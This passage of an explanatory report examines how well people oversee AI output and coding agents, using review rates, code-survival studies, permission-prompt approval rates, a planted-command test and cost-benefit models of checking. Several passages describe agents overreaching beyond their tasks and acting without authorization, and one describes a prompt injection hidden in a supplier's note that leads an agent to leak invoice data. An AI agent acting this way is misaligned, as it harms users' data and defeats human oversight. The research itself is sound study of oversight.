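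*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects merging unreviewed code skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This suggests maintainers decide what to check partly by how much harm a mistake could do. Averaging the two rates would make this selective review look like general carelessness.

Prolific contributors can distort the figures in a similar way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates at 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to be reviewed by another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have come mainly from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code and get few reviews.

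### What a flat revert rate can hide

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it caused a problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even as human review declined. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only modestly, from 91% to 85%.

These figures are useful evidence that the increase in AI-written code did not cause a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that reviewers were still catching errors. The merge rate is particularly weak evidence of this, because a team that approved everything unread would have a merge rate of 100%. A revert at least requires someone to notice a problem, but the number of reverts depends on how many bugs there were, how many the reviewers caught, and how many of the rest people noticed later.

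The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 pull requests. It assumes that authors fix any bug a reviewer catches before merging, and that the team reverts any merged change if someone later finds a bug in it.

| Situation | Contain a bug | Reviewers catch | Bugs merged | Reverted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Fewer bugs, weaker review | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
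| Same bugs, weaker review, fewer noticed later | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

The revert rate is 2% in every row, although reviewers catch 60% of the bugs in the first row and 20% in the others. In the last row, twice as many bugs reach users as in the first. Something like this could happen if developers no longer know the code well enough to recognize when it misbehaves. But the company's AI review tools may also have caught bugs that human reviewers would have caught before, in which case the flat rate would reflect checking by the tools rather than by people.

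The revert rate can also fall while developers have more failed changes to undo. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold while pull requests had risen 1.8-fold. Counting reverts also misses bugs that developers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one, as well as problems that take longer than the study to appear. He and colleagues found no significant increase in bug fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, but they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code.

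### How long agent-written code survives

Several 2026 studies followed agent-written code for months after merging. One concern behind them is that agents produce "disposable" code, which passes review but soon needs rewriting. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* with 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. They followed each line until a later change modified or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

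Studies like this one report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at a given moment if they haven't been modified before then. A ratio below 1 means agent lines tend to last longer. Rahman and colleagues found a ratio of 0.83 when they gave every pull request equal weight. When they gave every line equal weight, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

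They give an example of why the weighting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, all of which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

Other choices can change the result too. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed the same projects in 88 ways. In nearly all of them, code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted about as long as human code or longer. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, the result depended on the statistical method. When they compared code across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses if they treated every line as independent, but in only 3 if they accounted for lines in the same project often changing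 together.

Even a reliable survival rate would be poor evidence of checking. Code can last because a reviewer made sure it was right, or because nobody has looked at it since. It can also change for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a new feature. And a person may not have made the change. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 projects and found that agents made nearly half of the changes that modified or deleted agent-written lines.

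Bug fixes are more informative, because each one suggests that an error got past any checking done before merging. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how soon agent and human lines changed overall (hazard ratio 1.11), but agent lines were corrected at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The gap could mean that reviewers checked agents' code less carefully, or that they were equally careful but the code had more bugs to begin with.

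The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 49% runs from 5% to 112%, and the researchers had to infer the purpose of most changes from their descriptions and file types. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified changes.

Xia and Miller also tested whether agents' code fared worse in projects that reviewed less. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, the hazard ratio for its agent-written code was about 6% higher. This measure counts every modification, not just bug fixes. The result is also only an association between projects, and teams that skip review may also build quickly and rewrite often. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.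 A project's review rate also doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

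## What do approval rates and approval times say about oversight of AI agents?

Approval rates and approval times are weak evidence of how well people oversee AI agents. A very fast approval can show that someone did not read a long request, but someone who approves slowly may not have read it either. A high approval rate may mean only that most requests were safe. To find out whether people stop harmful requests, researchers have to know which requests were harmful, and they have known this in only a few experiments.

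### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent runs commands by writing requests to a surrounding program, the harness, which carries them out and returns the results. Before carrying out some requests, the harness asks the user to allow or deny them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined.

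Which actions trigger an approval prompt depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Other agents, including Codex and Cursor, let the model change any file in the project without asking. Many prompts also let the user allow the action and turn off prompts for similar ones.

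Researchers use four measures of what people do with these prompts:

approval rate = requests approved ÷ requests shown to the user

approval latency = time of the decision − time the prompt appeared

automatic approval rate = sessions in which the agent never has to ask ÷ all sessions

interruption rate = turns that the user stops partway ÷ all turns

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or has to stop.

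The approval rate covers only requests that reach the user, so changing the permission settings can change the rate. A developer who sees 100 prompts and rejects three has an approval rate of 97%. If the developer then lets 60 routine commands run without asking, and rejects the same three of the remaining 40, the rate falls to 92.5%. The lower rate would make the developer look stricter, even though they review fewer of the agent's actions.

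### Cleaning approval times

At a reading speed of four words a second, a 40-word request takes ten seconds to read. Someone who approves it one second after it appears can't have read all of it. But a five-word command takes only about a second to read, and a programmer who has seen it many times may recognize it even faster.

Raw approval times therefore need cleaning before they can show anything about reading. The table is an invented log of six approvals by one person.

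| Request | Time to approve | What happened | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-word script | 1 s | The person did not read it all | Count it as too fast for full reading |
| The command that runs the project's tests, for the twentieth time | 1 s | The person recognized it | Compare it only with other familiar commands |
| Three file edits that appeared together | 15 s, 1 s, 1 s | The person read all three before the first click | Treat them as one decision of 17 s |
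| Installing a package | 20 min | The person was at lunch | Start the clock when they return, or leave it out |

The average of these six times is more than three minutes and the median is one second, but neither describes how the person reviewed any of the requests.

Cleaning the data can also remove good checks. In the log, someone who studies a script in another window for five minutes before approving it looks the same as someone who left to make coffee. If the researcher discards every time over two minutes, the most careful reviews are lost too. Very short times can also be misleading, because the person may have read the agent's description of the command before the approval prompt appeared.

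People also don't always need to read the whole request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, about 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. A glance at a file name takes less than a second and can be enough to catch a request to change the wrong file.

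Few studies publish approval times in enough detail to apply these corrections. The experiments described below report medians or totals. The usage figures Anthropic highlights measure how long Claude Code works between stops, not how long people take to decide. A full distribution would show what share of approvals came too quickly for people to have read what they approved, and whether that share grew over a session.

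### Slow approvals of unsafe requests

People can spend plenty of time on an approval prompt and still approve something harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the agent's instructions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four versions of the prompt.

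| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

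Participants who saw only a short description took a median of 16.3 seconds, enough to read about 65 words. They still approved more than half of the unsafe requests, often because the prompt lacked the information they needed. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the reader can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

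Decision times rose mainly with the amount of material on the screen. People who saw the log took the longest. Those who saw the same facts in a more organized form decided faster and approved fewer unsafe requests, though the difference in unsafe approvals is uncertain (95% interval from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more). Even so, decision times alone would not have been enough to rank the four groups by the quality of their decisions.

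Real approval prompts can be just as uninformative. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted documents or overwritten code. They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a user who carefully reads `python3 setup.py` learns that a script will run, but not what is in it.

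The reports show ways that review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. A user who reads a prompt and stops the agent in time has little reason to post about it, and nobody knows how many harmless approvals there were for each report. Zhong and colleagues also counted flaws that people noticed before any damage occurred.

### Why a 97% approval rate can be reasonable

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many users click through by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

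The same approval rate could come from very different reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. One reads every request and rejects nine of the dangerous ones, along with 21 safe ones that they would rather handle differently. The other rejects 30 at random without reading any, and will usually stop none of the dangerous ones.

A careful user would approve nearly every action if nearly all of them were safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that run on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This makes a high approval rate less surprising, but 0.8% isn't the share of Claude Code's approval prompts that are dangerous, since some reversible actions do harm and users want many irreversible ones.

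The approval rate sets an upper limit on how many dangerous requests people can have stopped. If 5% of requests were dangerous and users rejected 3% of all requests, they approved at least two fifths of the dangerous ones, even if every request they rejected was dangerous. To use this limit, a researcher needs to know how many requests were dangerous.

Changes in the rate are equally hard to interpret. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93%, so the share of rejections has more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer requests they objected to. The company may also have calculated the two figures differently.

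Users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of work that Claude presents before starting, which is a much higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic treats this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. The contrast does suggest that people aren't approving everything out of habit. But they would reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care, because a plan is a draft that they have more reason to disagree with, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for changes.

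### The planted-command test

Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew which request was dangerous. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a "clearly dangerous" command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

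Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier reviews Claude's actions so the user doesn't have to. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected six that auto mode allowed and, by subtraction, both allowed another 110.

With more than 1,000 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how well the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, because Anthropic does not report their false alarm rate (the share of safe commands they rejected). If that rate was 3%, the share of all prompts that ordinary users reject, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, so they could tell the difference to some extent. If they rejected 13.6% of safe commands too, they couldn't tell the difference.

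The testers were also working outside their own projects, so they had no code, passwords or customers to protect. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who knows a project well might more easily notice a command that doesn't belong there. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than someone hurrying to finish work.

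The company had a reason to want this result, because it supports the article's announcement that auto mode will become the default for several types of subscription. The article describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so readers can't judge how easy they were to recognize. On a harder set of 52 actions, which Claude had attempted in real sessions without proper authorization, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. The low human catch rate may still be accurate, but an independent test with published commands and false alarm rates would be more convincing.

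Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may work on different projects from those who don't. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often serious harm occurs in either mode.

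### Overreach in a simulated day

An experiment from August 2026 found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analyzed results from 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a day, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

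Participants worked under one of three arrangements. Some decided on every action. Others decided only on ten actions that a model referred to them, including all seven that overreached. The third group, the policy group, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information), and then decided on the actions that their rules left open. The average times in the table are Yan's totals divided by the number of prompts, and they cover both necessary and overreaching actions.

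| Arrangement | Prompts for overreaching actions | Share approved | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 238 | 40.3% | 7.9 s |
| Decide on actions referred by a model | 308 | 46.1% | 12.0 s |
| Set rules, then decide on the rest | 199 | 66.8% | 9.0 s |

The 66.8% covers only the overreaching actions that the policy group was asked about. Their "never" rules blocked another 31 without a prompt, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. People who objected strongly to an action may have ruled it out in advance, leaving the prompts to those more willing to approve it. But this explains only part of the difference between the groups. With the automatic decisions included, 148 of 245 overreaching actions (60.4%) went ahead, still a far higher share than in the group that decided on every action.

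Yan could not establish why. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some extra people only for the policy group, which weakens the random assignment, but an analysis of the first 94 eligible participants gave a similar result.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Participants who decided on every action approved 88.2% of the assistant's requests to call the airport and confirm their flight. The call was outside the assigned task, but many people would welcome it. Excluding these requests, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40.3% to 32.4%.

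Other approvals conflicted with what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, someone in the policy group was later prompted to approve something they had said the assistant should never do. They approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or approved it without much thought.

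### Why the results differ

The people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment rejected 59.7% of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Seven in 18 actions in Yan's experiment were overreaching, but each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary prompts.

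The share of bad requests also changes the approval rate directly. Yan's participants who decided on every action approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, or about 73% overall. If only 1% of the actions had been overreaching and they had judged each kind the same way, they would have approved about 94% overall. The gap between 73% and Claude Code's 97% is therefore not evidence that Claude Code's users are less careful.

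The tasks also differed. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if they were supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, so the prompts interrupted what they saw as their real task. In this respect, the testers' situation was closer to a working programmer's.

The way actions were worded probably mattered too. Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas a programmer often has to work out what a command does from its syntax, which is harder and takes longer. Neither group had anything real at stake, but Yan's participants could easily imagine a stranger reading their own messages, while the testers were looking after an environment that belonged to nobody.

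Session length does not fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The studies differ in so many ways that their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Do people get used to approving?

People tend to respond less to something they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In the planted-command test, the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Either habituation or tiredness could explain this drop.

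Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked fastest from the start. This would be less of a concern if Anthropic placed the command at random, but the article does not describe how it chose the position. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize.

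*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 code reviewers over months and examined 11,429 of their reviews. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. They approved in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Their average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

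Over the same period, the median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time includes waiting, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more thorough. Yu and colleagues conclude that pull requests waited longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting the code, but their data don't include inspection time.

The decline in comments is better evidence of habituation, but improvements in agents' code could also explain it. Reviewers have to say what is wrong when they ask for changes, but they can approve without commenting, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as careful. Yu and colleagues found that the same pool of reviewers did not become more lenient toward human-written code, which counts against a general drop in standards but doesn't rule out that agents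 got better.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit either. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Ignoring repeated requests to run the same tests is sensible if the person still notices a different one, but the planted-command test suggests that many people wouldn't.

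### Interruption as a form of oversight

Instead of approving each action, a user can let an agent work, watch what it does, and stop it if something goes wrong. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

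Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. Automatic approvals alone would suggest that experienced users had given up on oversight. The interruptions make that less likely, but they don't show that these users were watching closely enough to catch a serious mistake.

The trend may also reflect who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start. If they also gave Claude longer tasks, each turn would have included more work they might want to interrupt, and interruptions per turn could rise even if they paid no more attention.

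Many interruptions have little to do with checking. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them and found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Only the corrections, and perhaps some cases of Claude doing too much, suggest that the user had compared the agent's work with what they wanted.

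Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less often because fewer things went wrong.

Interruptions and later reviews can also come too late. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents mid-task, and 52.3% said they check the result afterward. Both can work well for code that is easy to restore, but not for a leaked password. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in their collection involved losses the user could not fully recover. Researchers could measure how well users interrupt agents by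 planting a simulated harmful action in an automatically approved session and recording whether the user stops it before it finishes.

Approval rates will cover less of what agents do as automatic approval spreads. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The prompts people see then will be an unusual sample, so their approval rate won't be comparable with the 97% rate.

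## How much checking is enough?

How much checking is enough depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how long a check takes. A low checking rate can therefore be reasonable. Someone who never opens the source an AI gives for a shop's opening hours may be using their time well, as may a developer who barely reads an AI's repeated requests to run the same tests. To call either of them careless, a researcher has to know how often they should have checked, and most of the studies described so far did not try to work this out.

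### Complacency and the optimal rate

Aviation researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Investigators have attributed several incidents partly to complacency, meaning that pilots did not monitor an automated system closely enough. Moray and Inagaki, who studied how people supervise such systems, argued that complacency can be judged only against an optimal rate of sampling, which is how often an ideal operator would look at each instrument. An operator with ten instruments can't watch them all at once, so even one who samples at the optimal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency.

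*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) found that definitions of complacency generally have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than optimally or below a normative rate, and performs worse as a result. Researchers have often inferred complacency only from failures that people missed or caught late, which Merritt and colleagues consider somewhat circular because the definition already includes the bad outcome. They also note that operators mainly neglect reliable automation when they have other tasks to do, and that shifting attention to those tasks may be rational.

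Their own survey shows how hard the definition is to apply. They asked 475 online workers how often they would monitor automated systems in hypothetical scenarios, and treated less monitoring as more complacency. Answers to their new questions about attitudes to monitoring correlated with this measure (r = −0.42). But without an optimal rate for each scenario, a low answer could also reflect a sensible division of attention.

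Researchers can calculate an optimal rate of checking for a simple task, but the result depends on the costs they assume. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the cost of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, even though a more reliable system would seem to need less monitoring. Participants with highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they improved over time, which would be unexpected if they were becoming complacent.

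### A rule for a single check

A simpler calculation works for one AI output and one possible check. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that the check finds and fixes the error if there is one, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the time or money the check takes. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of the person's time.

Someone who skips the check loses p × L on average. Someone who checks pays c every time, and still loses L when the output is wrong and the check fails, so their average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

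p × d × L > c

For example, an AI might be wrong 2% of the time, and a one-minute check might catch 80% of its errors. If an uncaught error would take 50 minutes to repair, the check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 minutes on average. That is less than the minute it takes, so the person should skip it. If an uncaught error would take 100 minutes to repair, the average saving is 1.6 minutes, so the person should check. The check breaks even when the repair would take 62.5 minutes.

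People can often choose a quicker check instead. The table compares the one-minute check with a ten-second glance that catches 30% of errors.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Type of check | Average saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 min | One minute | 0.80 min | −0.20 min |
| 50 min | Ten-second glance | 0.30 min | +0.13 min |
| 100 min | One minute | 1.60 min | +0.60 min |
| 100 min | Ten-second glance | 0.60 min | +0.43 min |

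A glance is the best option when an error would waste 50 minutes, and the longer check is better when an error would waste 100. If a log recorded only the longer checks, someone who chose correctly every time would appear to ignore all the low-stakes outputs.

The checking rate also doesn't show whether a person checks the right things. For example, a person might have 100 outputs and only the one-minute check. An error would waste 100 minutes in each of 10 high-stakes outputs and 50 minutes in each of the other 90. Compared with checking nothing, checking just the 10 high-stakes outputs saves an average of 6 minutes in total, checking 10 at random loses about 1.2, and checking all 100 loses 12. A 10% checking rate can therefore be the best possible policy or a slight waste of time, depending on which outputs the person checks.

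The rule assumes that checking a correct output takes only the time c, but a check can also lead someone to reject it. If a person wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs they check, and each mistake wastes 20 minutes, this adds about a minute per check on average. Checking would then take about 2 minutes per output, more than the 1.6 minutes it saves when an error would waste 100 minutes.

### What the rule leaves out

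People rarely know p. An AI's average error rate may be available, but the rate could be much higher for the kind of question a particular person asks. People also learn about errors largely by checking, so someone who stops because the AI seems reliable may not notice if it gets worse. Even after 50 thorough checks that find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, the one-minute check would save an average of 2.4 minutes if an error wastes 50, so skipping it would be a mistake. Checking some outputs can therefore be worthwhile just to get a better estimate of p.

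The person who checks AI output often doesn't bear the whole loss from an error. A doctor spends the minute it takes to check an AI-drafted note, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose. If an error would take up 30 minutes of the doctor's time and do the patient harm equivalent to losing 3,000 minutes, the one-minute check saves the doctor only about half a minute on average, but it saves the two of them the equivalent of about 48 minutes in total. Hospitals and regulators may therefore reasonably want more checking than users would choose for themselves. Expressing an injury in minutes also requires a moral judgment, which can't be derived from the formula.

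Checking can keep a person's skills in practice, which is useful even when the output is right. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Those who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it than those who had practiced without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. When an error would waste 50 minutes, practice worth just over 0.2 minutes per check would make the one-minute check worthwhile, but this benefit is hard to estimate because it may appear only months later.

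### Judging the outcome or the strategy

If skipping a check can be the right decision, a person can accept a wrong answer without having been careless. The usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't allow for this, because it depends on whether the output turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that people can't know whether their reliance is appropriate until they see the outcome, and that identical decisions can get opposite grades. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical details are unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults, so by this definition a lender who follows the AI both times relies on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

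They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's recommendation if they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong, this counts as overreliance under outcome grading but as appropriate under strategy grading.

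Strategy grading would change the interpretation of some experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, most people got the questions wrong on their own, and Theta got half of them right. A typical participant with no other information would therefore have done at least as well, on average, by following Theta as by relying on their own knowledge, so some of what the researchers count as overreliance could have been a reasonable strategy. However, participants didn't know how accurate Theta was, and they had other information, such as self-contradictory explanations. Fok and Weld's definition can take such details into account. Their example is experienced photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it tends to fail.

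Strategy grading is harder to use in research, because the researcher has to decide what each person could reasonably have expected. It also doesn't determine whether a person should check the AI's output. The definition compares the AI with the person working alone, and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time would nearly always do better. But a one-minute check that catches 80% of this AI's errors would still be worthwhile if an error were worse than losing 125,000 minutes, or about a year of full-time work. A serious accident could easily be worse than that.

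### When checking is difficult

Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the AI gives. They use solving a maze as an example of a task that does. Finding a way through can take a long time, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, a valid path may still exist. By contrast, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the factors that influenced its prediction, but the list doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

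Fok and Weld's table of earlier research covers 29 combinations of a paper and a task. They judged that in 24 of these, the AI's explanations did not let people verify its answers. People working with the AI did better than either alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. In the other five combinations, people could verify the answers, and people working with the AI did better than either alone in all five. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves. They describe verifiability as a spectrum, so knowing each study's result could have influenced how they classified borderline cases.

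Most of the 29 tasks involve predicting or classifying something, such as a person's income or whether a review is fake. People may find it easier to check answers with sources or code they can run, so the claim about "most tasks" may not hold for everyday chatbot use. Where it holds, d is close to zero, and even a diligent person has little reason to check. A low checking rate in such a task raises the question of whether people should use the AI for it at all.

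### Changing the cost of a check

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or errors have more serious consequences. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with a total of 731 online participants. Participants were shown mazes and had to pick the correct exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The table shows how the main results relate to the effort and benefit of checking.

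| What the researchers changed | Term in the rule | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Used medium mazes (25 × 25) instead of easy ones (10 × 10), without showing a path | Higher c | Increased |
| Highlighted the AI's path in easy or medium mazes | Lower c, perhaps only slightly | No clear change |
| Highlighted the AI's path in hard mazes (50 × 50) | Lower c | Decreased |
| Described the path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Higher c | Increased |
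| Paid a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer | Higher L | Decreased |

Most of these results fit the cost-benefit account, but the researchers had also predicted that highlighting would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and they found no such reduction. They suggest those mazes may not have been hard enough. That is possible, but without a separate measure of effort, the account can explain almost any null result this way.

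The studies measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they checked. A participant who tried to solve a large maze, got lost and accepted the AI's wrong answer would count as overrelying, so larger mazes may have made checks fail more often as well as take more effort. Another weakness is that the researchers did not randomly assign participants to see written or highlighted paths. They recruited the written-path group later and compared it with people from the first study.

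The bonus study is better evidence that people choose how much effort to put in, because the same people worked for both bonuses. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of its mazes. If a check caught 80% of the errors, it would earn a participant an average of 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. At the base pay of 20 cents a minute, a check would be worth up to 30 seconds with the larger bonus, but less than one second with the smaller one. Participants who hardly checked for a one-cent bonus would have been following the rule.

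In an exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the AI's path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that overreliance can disappear when checking takes almost no effort. However, a real AI that could mark its own errors would have little need for a person to find them.

### A model of when people check

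The cost-benefit rule concerns when people should check. Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed or tested, is about when they do and what they learn from it. It covers people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, with help from an AI's verdict, and then read a correct explanation from another source. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a person checks the evidence is:

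q = T + (1 − T) × h(r, e, s)

T is 1 if the person can't answer without checking, and 0 if they could copy the AI's verdict. The function h gives a probability that falls as the AI's perceived reliability (r) and the effort of checking (e) rise, and increases with the person's confidence in their own ability to evaluate evidence (s). When T is 1, q is 1 whatever the person thinks of the AI. Otherwise, q equals h.

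Perceived reliability, r, is a weighted average of what people have heard about the AI and what they have seen it do. For example, someone might hear that an AI is right 80% of the time and give this as much weight as seeing ten verdicts themselves. If they then see 24 correct verdicts in a row, r rises to (10 × 0.8 + 24) ÷ 34, or about 94%. In this model, a warning about errors loses its effect unless people also encounter errors.

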